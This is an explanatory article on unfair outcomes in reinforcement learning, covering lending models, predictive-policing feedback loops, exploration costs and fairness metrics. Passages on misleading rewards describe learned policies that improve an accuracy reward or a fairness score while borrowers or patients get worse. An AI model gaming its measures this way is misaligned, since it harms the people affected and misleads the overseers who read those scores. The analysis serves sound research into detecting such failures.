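# Unfair Outcomes in Reinforcement Learning and How They Are Detected and Corrected

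## Reinforcement learning and the ways its outcomes can be unequal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for the results. Engineers use it to control robots, recommend products, place adverts and train chatbots. Many of these decisions affect people, and a system that earns the highest total reward can still leave one group worse off than another for years. Researchers who work on fairness in reinforcement learning study how such gaps arise, how to measure them, and how to train systems that avoid them.

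### A bank that learns to lend

Suppose a bank uses software to decide on loan applications one at a time, and each applicant belongs to group A or group B. The *state* is the information available for the decision, such as the applicant's credit score, income, debts and perhaps group. The *action* is to approve or deny the loan. The *reward* is a number that measures the result for the bank. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) defines it as a(y − c), where a is 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial, y is 1 if the applicant can repay and 0 if not, and c is the cost of making the loan. If c is 0.7, a repaid loan earns 0.3, a default loses 0.7 and a denial earns nothing. Approving applicants who repay with probability p then earns p − 0.7 on average, so a bank that considers only the current loan should approve anyone whose chance of repaying is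 above 70%.

A *policy* is the rule that chooses an action in each state, or sets a probability for each action (such as an 80% chance of approving a given type of applicant). Training searches for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of rewards over time, in which later rewards usually count for less. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the formula G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the current reward counts. If a repaid loan earns a reward of 0.3 and a default earns −0.7, then with γ = 0.9, two repaid loans followed by a default give a return of 0.3 + 0.27 − 0.567 = 0.003. The same three loans give −0.187 if the default comes first.

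The discount factor γ can determine who gets a loan. Suppose an applicant has a 65% chance of repaying, so approving them now loses 0.05 on average. If they repay, they return next year with a better score and a 90% chance of repaying, and the bank approves a second loan worth 0.2 on average. Otherwise, they go elsewhere. The *action value*, written Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. With γ = 0.9, Q(s, approve) is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.067, while Q(s, deny) is zero, so the bank approves the first loan. With γ below about 0.38, it denies the loan. If a larger share of group B than of other applicants has a 65% chance of repaying, the bank's choice of γ affects group B more.

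Training algorithms often use a related quantity, the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. If the current policy approves half of these applicants, its average value is 0.0335, so approval has an advantage of +0.0335 and denial has an advantage of −0.0335.

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain any history that matters. A *bandit*, named after the slot machine, is a simpler problem in which an action earns a reward but does not change later situations. In a contextual bandit, the system receives some information before it acts, such as the web page on which an advert will appear. A bandit does not accurately describe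 the bank's lending, because a default lowers the person's credit score and so affects their next application.

The bank does not know at first how likely anyone is to repay, so its software must sometimes take an action other than the one that looks best to find out what happens. This is called *exploration*. A common method is to take the apparently best action most of the time and a random one with some small probability ε. Exploration can help people about whom the bank has little data. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) describes a study by Li and colleagues that used records of 88,666 job applications to a Fortune 500 firm. An exploring bandit algorithm more than doubled the share of Black and Hispanic people among the applicants it selected, and also improved the quality of the selection. Supervised learning, which fits a model to past outcomes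 and does not explore, also improved hiring rates but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. But exploration can hurt applicants as well as the bank, because a trial loan that goes wrong leaves the borrower in default.

An *online* learner can explore as it learns, while *offline* reinforcement learning has only a fixed record of decisions made under an earlier policy. For the bank, that record contains only what its former loan officers chose to try. According to *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024), the main difficulty is that the learner cannot collect new data to correct its mistakes.

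Many of the systems in this field learn by *policy gradient*. The software runs the current policy, estimates the advantage of each action it took, and adjusts the policy's parameters so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. Large adjustments from one batch of data can wreck a policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO to prevent this. PPO takes the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and maximises the average of min(ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage), where clipping holds the ratio between, say, 0.8 and 1.2. If the old policy approved a certain kind of applicant half the time and approval has a positive advantage, raising that probability above 60% in one update does not increase the objective any further. On seven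 simulated robot tasks, with random behaviour scored at 0 and the best result at 1, this clipping averaged 0.82 and the version with no limit averaged −0.39. The PPO objective does not refer to groups, so training does not take group outcomes into account unless the designer puts them into the reward or adds a constraint.

### Two tests for a single round of decisions

A *sensitive attribute* is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that defines the groups compared in an assessment of fairness. Deleting it from the data is a poor remedy for unfairness. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) explain in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that other features often predict the missing attribute. For example, an address can stand in for race where neighbourhoods are segregated.

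*Demographic parity* holds when each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate. If 100 people apply from each group and the bank approves 60 from A and 30 from B, the approval rates differ by 30 percentage points, so demographic parity fails.

*Equal opportunity* holds when qualified people in each group receive the favourable decision at the same rate. Suppose 80 applicants from A and 40 from B would repay, and the bank approved only applicants who would repay. It has then approved 60 of the 80 in A and 30 of the 40 in B, or 75% of each, so the same decisions satisfy equal opportunity.

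Hardt and colleagues argue for equal opportunity instead of demographic parity. A bank with perfect foresight would approve the 80 applicants from A and 40 from B who would repay, but demographic parity would forbid this. Parity also allows the bank to be careless with one group. The bank could approve 45 people from each group, choosing reliable borrowers from A and picking at random from B. On average, 18 of the 45 from B would repay and 27 would default. The approval rates would match, but only 45% of the good borrowers in B would get a loan, compared with 56% in A. This can happen unintentionally when the bank has little data on group B.

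One weakness of equal opportunity is that it takes the difference between 80 and 40 as given, whatever produced it. Hardt and colleagues prove that two situations can have identical statistics for group, decision and outcome, yet differ in how those quantities depend on one another, in ways that matter to most people's sense of fairness. No test that uses only those statistics can tell the two situations apart.

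### What changes when decisions repeat

Both tests describe one round of lending, but the bank's decisions change the people who apply in later rounds. In the model of Valdrighi and colleagues, an approval affects applicants' later features, such as their financial history, and through them their later ability to repay, but not their ability to repay the current loan. The 27 people from group B who defaulted return with lower scores. A rule that equalises approvals this year may therefore widen the gap in creditworthiness by next year. This is an example of a *feedback loop*, in which decisions shape the people or data behind later decisions. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) cites earlier work showing that repeatedly enforcing demographic parity or equal opportunity can worsen group disparities, sometimes by more than simply maximising utility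 would.

The bank's decisions also determine what data it gets, since it learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them. Valdrighi and colleagues call outcomes observed only for some people *selective labels* and show that a fairness check restricted to approved applicants can mislead. In the extreme case, equal opportunity, the measured gap is always zero because the approval rate among approved applicants is 100% in both groups, however many good borrowers from B the bank turned away. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it doesn't need repayment data.

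Outcomes can also be unequal because return adds up rewards over everyone, regardless of how they are distributed between groups. Suppose 900 applicants come from A and 100 from B, and the bank must use one scoring rule for both. One rule earns 0.20 per applicant from A but denies loans to everyone in B, for a total of 180. Another earns 0.19 per applicant from A and 0.08 per applicant from B, for a total of 179. Training to maximize return favors the first rule, for a gain of one unit. The reward here is also the bank's profit, and applicants may want something quite different, so Valdrighi and colleagues define a separate utility function for them.

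### Three subjects that share the name "fair RL"

The bank example belongs to research on equal outcomes for demographic groups, as does work on hiring and lending. Gajane and colleagues use the term "societal fairness" for the aim of removing unfavourable treatment based on race, gender, age and similar traits.

A large body of work on fairness in reinforcement learning is about fair sharing among agents or users. Network engineers, for example, don't want some data flows to stall while others run at full speed. A traffic-light controller that minimises total waiting time may keep cars on a quiet road waiting indefinitely, so researchers train it to balance the waits on each road instead. Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that one definition of fairness used in this work, from Zimmer and colleagues, assumes that all users are identical. That assumption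 is reasonable for data flows but strong for loan applicants, whose groups may start from very different positions. Some of the mathematics still applies in such cases, notably the *welfare function*, a formula that turns the benefits of several parties into one number to maximise.

Other papers use reinforcement learning only as a tool for producing an ordinary classifier. Wang and Deng, whose work Gajane and colleagues summarise, wanted to reduce racial bias in face recognition. They used deep Q-learning, which estimates action values with a neural network, to choose a training setting, the margin, for non-white faces. The MDP describes the training of the classifier, and the faces do not change in response to its decisions, so the result is no evidence that a policy acting on people year after year will treat them fairly. Gajane and colleagues still list it beside hiring, under societal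 fairness, and a reader who counts successes of "fair RL" from such lists will count too many.

*Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) introduced the study of fairness in bandits. Under its rule, a lender, for example, may never favour a worse applicant over a better one, even while it is still learning which is which. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, 2016; presented at a conference in 2017) extended the rule to MDPs and judged each action by its long-term value Q instead of its immediate reward. Reuel and Ma date the study of fairness in reinforcement learning to that paper, although their survey also lists earlier work on fair sharing, including a 2010 project on air traffic.

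In a 2022 review, Gajane and colleagues found that practical work on societal fairness lagged behind the theory, and that researchers seldom used social-science evidence to choose a fairness measure. In 2024, Reuel and Ma found definitions of fairness so inconsistent that some were incompatible, and no structured way to choose among them. They also found that little fairness research covered language models trained from human feedback, and that researchers tended to treat fairness as a goal only for the final step. In May 2026, *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* still described the wider literature on fair algorithms as largely confined to static or short-horizon settings.

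## How unfair outcomes arise

### A total hides who receives it

The bank with 900 applicants from group A and 100 from group B preferred the scoring rule that gave B no loans, because it earned one unit more in total than the other rule. That result depends on B's share of the applicants. Switching to the other rule loses 0.01 for each applicant from A and gains 0.08 for each applicant from B, so it increases total earnings once B makes up more than a ninth of the applicants. If B's share were 12% instead of 10%, the same software with the same reward would lend to group B.

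Group size would not matter if the bank could set a separate cut-off for each group and had no other constraint. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, explain that the bank's loss is then a sum with one term per group, and each term depends only on that group's cut-off, so the bank can optimise them separately. Size matters when the bank cannot choose the cut-offs independently, for example because it uses a single scoring rule or must approve both groups at the same rate.

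A limited budget also makes decisions about one group depend on the other, and the more profitable group then comes first. With a loan cost of 0.7, an applicant who has a 90% chance of repaying earns the bank 0.20 on average, and one with a 75% chance earns 0.05. Both are worth approving, but a bank with money for only 100 loans will give them all to applicants of the first kind if it can find enough of them. If most of those applicants belong to A, B gets very little. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar incentive in advertising. An agency that profits from clicks may show adverts only to people with very high interest and pass over groups whose average interest is lower, even when the advert is for education or a job. Meta's delivery of housing adverts has raised a related concern, and a language model trained on pooled human ratings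 can favour the preferences of the majority of its raters.

The neglected group may also leave. Reuel and Ma give the example of a video platform whose algorithm promotes white creators more than minority creators, until the minority creators go elsewhere and the content becomes more uniform. Suppose B makes up 12 of every 100 applicants to the bank, and three of those 12 switch to a competitor. B's share falls to 9 in 97, or about 9%, and the rule that denies everyone in B now earns more.

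An engineer who watches only the total return will see it rise and level off, as it does in successful training. Plotting each group's return separately would show that group B's return stays at zero.

### Loans change the borrowers

Suppose the bank approves half of each group, which satisfies demographic parity. Approved applicants repay 90% of the time in A and 60% of the time in B. Repayment adds 10 points to a credit score and default removes 20, so the expected change for an approved applicant is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = +7 in A and 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 in B. If rejected applicants keep their old scores, the average rises by 3.5 points in A and falls by 1 point in B. One round of lending therefore widens the gap by 4.5 points, while the engineer's fairness dashboard still shows equal approval rates.

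The default penalty determines whether B's approved applicants lose points on average. With a penalty of 15 points they break even, and with a penalty of 10 they gain 2. Approved applicants in A gain 7.5 and 8 points respectively, so the gap widens in both cases. *FairSense* (2025) proposes simulating such loops to analyse a system's long-term fairness. It lists the default penalty and the approval threshold among the factors that determine a loop's strength, and warns that developers may find the combined effect hard to foresee.

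Liu and colleagues modelled the general effect of one round of lending decisions. A person with score x repays with probability ρ(x), and a loan changes that person's score by Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x)) on average. In the example above, c₊ is 10 and c₋ is −20. The change in a group's average score is the sum of Δ(x) over its approved members, divided by the size of the whole group. The researchers call a positive change *improvement*, zero change *stagnation*, and a negative change decline or *active harm*. A policy causes *relative harm* if it leaves the group with a smaller change than pure profit maximisation would.

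With these numbers, a loan raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. Banks approve the safest applicants first, so as the approval rate increases from zero, the group's average score rises until the next applicant has a two-thirds chance of repaying, then falls. Suppose that of 100 people in B, 10 have a 90% chance of repaying, 10 have a 75% chance, 30 have a 45% chance, and the other 50 have a lower chance. The top 50 repay 60% of the time on average, as before.

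| Share of B approved | Chance of repayment of the last people added | Change in B's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | +0.70 |
| 20% | 75% | +0.95 |
| 30% | 45% | +0.30 |
| 50% | 45% | −1.00 |

A cautious bank that requires an 80% chance of repayment approves 10% of B, and B's average rises by 0.70. A fairness rule that raises the approval rate to 20% increases B's average by more. Above an approval rate of about 24%, B gains less than it would from the profit-maximising bank, and above about 35% its average falls.

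The profit-maximising bank does no active harm here. Liu and colleagues prove that this holds whenever every loan with a positive expected profit also raises the borrower's expected score. They find this condition plausible for lending because a bank loses the amount it lent when a borrower defaults but earns only interest when the borrower repays. The condition would fail for a lender that broke even at, say, a 60% chance of repayment, perhaps by charging very high interest, because some of its profitable loans would lower the borrower's expected score.

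The common approval rate under a parity rule depends on the sizes of the groups. The bank chooses the rate that earns the most overall, and if B is small, that will be close to the rate it would choose for A alone. If A's rate is 50%, B ends up near the bottom row of the table. Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity causes decline in the disadvantaged group when that group is a small enough share of the population and the other group's profit-maximising rate is above the point of harm.

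Equal opportunity can overshoot in the same way, and it can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose A and B each have 100 people. In B, 20 people have a 95% chance of repaying and 80 have a 5% chance. In A, 40 have a 90% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. A profit-maximising bank approves only the 20 in B and the 40 in A. Its loans reach 19 of the 23 people in B who would repay (83%), but only 36 of the 66 in A (55%). Equal opportunity then requires the bank to lend more to A or less to B, although B already has the lower approval rate. Liu and colleagues show that in such cases B's approval rate falls below the profit-maximising rate. They also found settings in which parity does harm and equal opportunity helps, and others in which the reverse is true, so neither rule is safer in general.

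Their experiments on American credit scores from 2003 agreed with the theory. The model covers a single round, and they caution that over longer periods economic conditions may matter more than lending decisions.

In November 2026, Valdrighi and colleagues used a version of this model to ask when the lender also gains from approving more people in the disadvantaged group. The ten applicants in the table with a 75% chance of repaying matter here because they fall between the borrower's break-even point of two-thirds and the cautious bank's break-even point of 80%. The bank loses an average of 0.05 on each loan to them, but those who repay come back as better customers, and B's average score rises. The bank with a discount factor of 0.9 approved an applicant with a 65% chance of repaying for the same reason.

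Valdrighi and colleagues prove that if a lender gains or loses money only on approved loans, and repayment raises a person's later chance of repaying, then some fairer policy always beats ignoring fairness. After one round, it does at least as well on both the lender's loss and the fairness measure, and better on one of them. This result assumes that the fairness measure depends only on the worse-off group. If it is instead the gap between groups, the lender can also shrink it by rejecting people from the better-off group. The result then also requires that the lender's gain on the worse-off group outweigh its loss on the better-off group, and that the worse-off group not overtake the better-off one. On credit data covering white and Black Americans, low fairness weights were poor choices under these costs.

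A single correction may not be enough to close a gap in scores. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) reports a simulation on synthetic data in which differences in credit scores persisted even under the fair models, and suggests recalibrating the fairness constraints periodically. The gap at any moment reflects both current and earlier decisions, and separating their effects requires causal analysis.

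### Patrols find crime where they look

A feedback loop can also arise when people stay the same and only the records change. Police forces use *predictive policing* software, which relies on past crime records, to decide where to send patrols. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) model a force with one officer and two districts as an urn of balls, red for the first district and black for the second. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the district of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The proportion of red balls is both the software's estimate of the first district's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes there next.

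If both districts have the same crime rate, the urn's long-run proportion is random rather than half and half, and its distribution depends only on the balls at the start. Starting with one ball of each colour, every proportion from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The officer never learns that the districts are the same, because a few early discoveries in one district lead to more visits and more discoveries there.

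Unequal rates make the result worse. Suppose a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in the first district and 11% of the time in the second. If patrols were proportional to crime, 52% would go to the second district. In the urn model, 100% eventually go there. Suppose 90 of every 100 patrols already go to the second district. They find 9.9 crimes on average, while the other ten find 1. The second district therefore supplies 90.8% of the new records, slightly more than its share of patrols, so that share rises again. The same happens from any starting share between 0 and 100%.

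Ensign and colleagues tested the model with estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California. The two districts with the most recorded incidents had about 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, so the first should have received 56.7% of patrols, but in the simulation it received all of them. Residents' reports help because they arrive whether or not an officer is present, but the urn still settled on the wrong proportion when these reports and officers' discoveries had equal weight.

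The proposed correction is a filter that discards some of the incidents officers discover. If 90% of patrols go to one district, the filter drops 90% of the incidents discovered there and 10% of those discovered in the other district. With patrol shares of x and 1 − x and crime rates of λ₁ and λ₂, the chance of adding a record is x × λ₁ × (1 − x) for the first district and (1 − x) × λ₂ × x for the second. Both expressions contain x × (1 − x), which cancels, so new records arrive in the ratio λ₁ to λ₂. An engineer can apply the filter to the input data without changing the prediction software. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial system, the uncorrected forecasts varied widely from run to run. With the filter, they stayed around the right proportion, though with a lot of noise.

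Dropping discoveries in proportion to patrols assumes that officers discover crimes, and residents report them, at rates that match the true crime rates. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) discuss earlier work by Akpinar and colleagues on simulated crime in Bogotá. Models trained on victims' reports predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims report less, regardless of the actual crime rate, and this correction would not fix that.

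Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare predictive policing with the older *hot spots policing*, which uses simple statistics to send officers to areas with high recorded crime. Both produced feedback loops. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it could become the less fair of the two over a longer period. In some cases the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, unlike in earlier studies of other cities. The urn model explains why patrols concentrate, but which residents receive them depends on the city and its records.

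Selective labels cause a similar problem in lending, because a bank only learns whether the applicants it approves repay. In an earlier study, Valdrighi and colleagues trained several reinforcement-learning algorithms in a simulated lending market. PPO, which ignores fairness, ended with an equal-opportunity gap (the difference between the groups' approval rates among qualified applicants) of 0.38. Three algorithms designed to limit this gap ended at 0.30, 0.37 and 0.41, because they measured it only on approved applicants, where both groups' approval rates are 100% and the gap is always zero. When the researchers gave one of them, POCAR, the true repayment ability of every applicant, its gap fell from 0.37 to 0.05, so the missing data accounted for most of its failure. An equal-opportunity gap of exactly zero from the start may therefore be a sign that it is being measured only on approved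 applicants.

### Who pays for exploration

Exploration is one way to get the missing data. The strongest evidence that it can help overlooked people comes from *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025), the full study behind the hiring result that Gajane and colleagues reviewed. The firm in the study rejects 95% of applicants based on their résumés. Li and colleagues trained two algorithms on interviews of people who had applied in 2016 and 2017, then had each algorithm choose whom to interview from the 39,947 applications received between January 2018 and April 2019. Each algorithm chose as many applicants as the recruiters had.

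The supervised model ranked applicants by their predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The bandit algorithm started from the same prediction and added a bonus for uncertainty, which was larger for applicants whose background differed from those in the training data. If two applicants had the same predicted chance, the one with the less familiar background would therefore score higher. After every 100 applicants, Li and colleagues added the available outcomes to the data and retrained the models.

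| Who selected | Black or Hispanic share of those selected | Women's share | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants. Their share of the supervised model's selections was roughly a third of that, and their share of the exploring algorithm's selections was nearly twice that. The exploring algorithm's hiring rate was 27%, compared with the supervised model's 32%, which may be because it tried uncertain candidates. Both rates are far above the recruiters' 10%.

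Li and colleagues ran this simulation on old records, which showed outcomes only for applicants whom the recruiters had interviewed. They estimated the two algorithms' hiring rates by giving extra weight to interviewed people who resembled the algorithms' choices. Those estimates would be too high if recruiters had screened out weak candidates for reasons absent from the data. But the firm assigned résumés to recruiters at random, and applicants selected by strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those selected by lenient ones, which makes such screening unlikely. The gain in diversity may not last, because the bonus shrinks as data accumulate and the extra interviews would continue only if the people who received them did well.

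*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) shows that exploration can also work against a minority. In its example, a navigation service sends drivers over one of two bridges without knowing which is faster. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the upper bridge. Most of the minority can reach only the lower one, but 5% of the minority can use either. The service uses an "optimistic" algorithm, which adds a bonus for uncertainty, like the one in the hiring study. The majority soon provides plenty of data on the upper bridge, so the service tends to send minority drivers who have a choice over the lower bridge to learn more about it. If the upper bridge is faster, these drivers lose time because the service also serves the majority. If it had served only the minority, it would have had more data on the lower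 bridge than on the upper one, and would have sent these drivers over the upper one.

*Regret* is the reward people lose when the system does not choose the best action for them. When the upper bridge is faster, the minority's regret over T drivers grows in proportion to √T with the majority present, but stays below a constant without it. When the lower bridge is faster, these results are reversed, so the majority's presence helps the minority. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can come close to the better result in both cases, because the data do not show quickly enough which bridge is faster.

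The loss in this example is small. The bridges differ by only 1/√T, so with a million drivers, each wrong choice loses 0.001. Only about 2,500 drivers have a choice, so together they can lose about 2.5 units. Still, the theorem shows that more data from other people can make a group worse off even when one policy would be best for everyone. Raghavan and colleagues also show that the problem nearly disappears when people's circumstances vary enough. Ordinary decisions then produce the needed data, and an algorithm that always takes the apparently best action does almost as well as any other, including for the minority.

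The two studies differ in what the person gets from a trial. An exploratory interview is an opportunity, and an applicant who fails it loses little. A traveler given an exploratory route just gets a worse route if the guess is wrong. A loan falls between the two. It can start a credit history, but under the earlier assumptions a borrower with a 60% chance of repaying loses 2 points on average, and 20 after a default. An engineer can check which groups bear the burden of exploration by marking exploratory decisions in the log, then comparing how many people in each group received one and what happened to them.

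### Rewards and records can mislead

Even with complete data and no exploration, a system can learn the wrong behavior because its reward measures the wrong thing. Li and colleagues count an applicant as good if the firm would hire them, and they acknowledge that this depends on managers who may be biased. Other common methods are worse because they reward a model for repeating recruiters' past rejections, including the mistaken ones. Some developers train a model to predict whom recruiters will interview, and others record everyone the recruiters turned down as a failed hire. In this firm's data, recruiters' choices would have been a poor guide to whom the firm would hire. Among interviewed applicants, those ranked highest by a model of the recruiters' choices were no more likely to be hired than the rest.

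Past records may also understate a group's abilities. Liu and colleagues prove that if recorded scores in the disadvantaged group are too low, the bank approves too few of its members, whether it only maximises profit or must also satisfy demographic parity. This strengthens the case for a fairness rule, because the approval rate can rise further before it does harm. In the earlier table, approving half of B lowered its average score by 1 point. If the 30 people recorded as having a 45% chance of repaying really had a 75% chance, the same decision would raise the average by 1.7 points.

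A less obvious problem is that a reward for accurate decisions can rise when borrowers become less creditworthy. When an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, the bank will be wrong half the time whatever it decides. Suppose it approves the loan, the applicant defaults, and their chance of repaying the next one drops to 20%. The bank can now reject them and be right 80% of the time. The 2026 analysis of delayed costs proves that a lender can improve its results this way if it counts wrong approvals and wrong rejections as its losses. A lender that counts only the profit or loss on its loans gains nothing from the drop in creditworthiness. The warning sign for an engineer is a reward that improves while a separately recorded outcome, such as borrowers' average credit score, gets worse.

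A fairness measure can have the same defect. Under equal opportunity, someone who stops being qualified drops out of the calculation. This matters when a rejection does more damage than an unsuccessful approval, as in medicine, where an untreated disease progresses but an ineffective treatment may leave the patient no worse off. Valdrighi and colleagues show that a stricter policy can then score better on such a measure, because the people it rejects deteriorate until they no longer count as wrongly rejected.

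## Choosing a definition of fairness for repeated decisions

A bank that wants to prevent such outcomes must choose a definition of fairness. It could treat the two groups equally in every round of lending, give them equal benefits over the years, aim for their credit scores to match eventually, or favour whatever earns the most reward in the long run. Each definition has its own formula, and a policy that satisfies one can fail the others. The bank has to choose before training because the choice determines what data it must collect and whether its software needs to know each applicant's group.

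### Should every round treat the groups equally?

Hu, Lear and Zhang (2024), in *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning*, define short-term fairness as equal outcomes, or equal performance of the policy, among the people who take part during a given period. For demographic parity the condition is

|P(approve at step t, given A) − P(approve at step t, given B)| ≤ ε for every step t,

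where ε is the largest gap the designer will accept. Equal opportunity has the same form but counts only applicants who would repay.

The bank can check parity from its own log on the same day. Hu and colleagues add that the law in some fields, such as American employment, may require this kind of equality, so they enforce it during and after training.

But parity in each round can widen the gap in credit scores, as it did for the bank that approved half of each group. It can also create evidence against the people it should help. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues, 2025) repeats a warning from earlier work that if an employer hires under-qualified women to meet a parity target, the women's results may later be used to justify hiring more men. A system that learns from its own hires could come to favor men in this way without anyone intending it.

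Equal opportunity places no limit on loans to people who will default. If the bank approves 75% of the applicants in each group who would repay, it satisfies the criterion whether it approves 5% or 50% of those in B who would default. The resulting defaults lower B's scores.

The length of a step also matters. If a step is a day and ten people from B apply that day, one decision moves B's approval rate by ten percentage points, so the daily gap will mostly reflect chance. Cimpean and colleagues compute their measures over the decisions made between any two dates. They also attach a time to each person's group membership, since a job applicant may be in an older age group by the time they reapply.

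### Why averaging daily rates misleads

A longer window needs a way to combine the days. The obvious one is to calculate each day's approval rate and take the average, which can hide a very large gap:

| Group | Day one | Day two | Average of daily rates | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 100 | 1 of 10 | 50% | 83% |
| B | 10 of 100 | 9 of 10 | 50% | 17% |

Each group made 110 applications. A received 91 loans and B received 19, yet their average daily approval rates are equal. The average gives both days the same weight although ten times as many people applied on day one. An approval on day one adds half a percentage point to a group's average, while an approval on day two adds five. A system that learns to equalise these averages can therefore satisfy the criterion with few approvals for B, by making them on quiet days. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Static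 Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, call this *temporal discrimination*, because decisions about members of the same group count for more or less depending on when they are made.

In one of their examples, a bank rejects everyone on the first day, including 100 applicants from a red group and one from a blue group. On the second day it approves everyone, one from the red group and 100 from the blue. Approval rates are equal across the groups on each day, so demographic parity holds exactly on both days, but over the two days the bank has approved 100 of 101 blue applicants and 1 of 101 red ones.

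Xu and colleagues count this gap in the overall rate as bias. Whether it is wrong surely depends on why the bank rejected everyone on the first day. A financial crisis would have affected anyone who applied then, but a bank that knew when each group tended to apply could produce the same figures on purpose, so the overall rate alone is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

The criterion that Xu and colleagues propose, *Equal Long-term Benefit Rate*, adds up the days before dividing. At each step the model records a group's supply S, such as the number of loans approved, and its demand D, such as the number of applications. The group's long-term benefit rate is

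E[Σ γᵗ S(t)] / E[Σ γᵗ D(t)],

where E means the expected value under the policy and γ is the discount factor. The policy's bias is the highest group's rate minus the lowest. With γ = 1, the example in the table gives 83% and 17%, a bias of about 65 percentage points. To adapt the formula to equal opportunity, the designer counts only applicants who would repay, in both S and D. If there is only one step, the formula reduces to the ordinary one-round criterion.

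The measure has two weaknesses. With γ below 1, it still gives less weight to later approvals and applications. A policy can also raise a group's approval rate by reducing the number of applications from that group. If 60 of B's 91 rejected applicants had given up without applying, B's rate would have been 38% instead of 17%, with no additional loans. An engineer who uses this criterion should therefore track the number of applications as well as the ratio.

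### Should the groups benefit equally over time?

An approval is only a rough measure of benefit, since a loan that ends in default hurts the borrower. A *return gap* compares what members of each group actually gain. If u(t) is the benefit to an average member of a group at step t, the group's return is J = E[Σ γᵗ u(t)], and the criterion is

|J(A) − J(B)| ≤ ε.

Suppose a repaid loan counts as +1 for the borrower and a default as −2. The bank approved half of each group, and 90% of approved borrowers repaid in A and 60% in B, so the average benefit is 0.35 in A and −0.10 in B. The approval rates are equal, but the return gap is 0.45 after one round.

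This criterion suits reinforcement learning because the algorithms already estimate returns. It also accounts for delay. With γ = 0.9, a benefit ten years from now counts for about 35% of the same benefit today, so a policy that serves A now and B later will show a gap in returns. But the designer has to choose what u contains, and that choice can determine the result. If u is the bank's profit on each group, equal returns may be a poor measure of how the applicants fared.

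A more basic objection is that equal gains preserve existing inequality. Suppose the average credit score is 700 in group A and 600 in group B, and the benefit is the change in score. If both groups gain 20 points, the return gap is zero, but B's average is still 100 points lower. To close the difference in scores, the policy must give B a larger gain than A, which violates the criterion. Hu and colleagues criticise earlier work for defining long-term fairness through rewards in this way without considering how it differs from fairness in a single round.

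The bank could also reach a return gap of zero by refusing everyone. This is an extreme case of *levelling down*, closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. Any criterion that limits only the difference between groups permits it. Welfare functions can avoid the problem because they count how much each group receives, as well as how equal the amounts are.

### Should the groups end up in the same condition?

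Hu and colleagues define long-term fairness as groups having the same distribution of features, such as credit scores, at a late stage of the process. They measure how far apart the distributions are with the *1-Wasserstein distance*, W₁. For credit scores, this is the smallest average number of points by which scores in group B would have to change for their distribution to match group A's. The criterion is W₁ ≤ ε, with W₁ measured at the end of the period.

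Comparing averages is simpler than using the Wasserstein distance, but it can miss large differences between groups. If everyone in A scores 600, while half of B scores 500 and half scores 700, both averages are 600. The Wasserstein distance is 100, because everyone in B would have to move by 100 points to match A. With a cut-off of 650, half of B would get loans and nobody in A would. The distance also shrinks as the groups' scores get closer, even if they do not overlap. A measure of overlap treats two groups that do not overlap as equally different whether they are 10 or 200 points apart, so a learner gets no credit for bringing them closer.

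Equal distributions make other kinds of fairness easier to achieve. If groups have the same distribution of scores and the chance of repayment depends only on the score, a single cut-off gives them equal approval rates and equal opportunity. Hu and colleagues presume that conflicts between short-term fairness criteria come from historical disadvantage and should ease as it disappears.

How much utility a lender loses by meeting a fairness requirement depends heavily on how long the lender can wait. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang require the groups' average scores to differ by at most α after the decisions. They define the *price of fairness* as the largest share of its utility that a decision-maker can lose by complying. For a single round, they prove that this share can approach 100% as α approaches zero, even if the groups start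 with nearly identical distributions.

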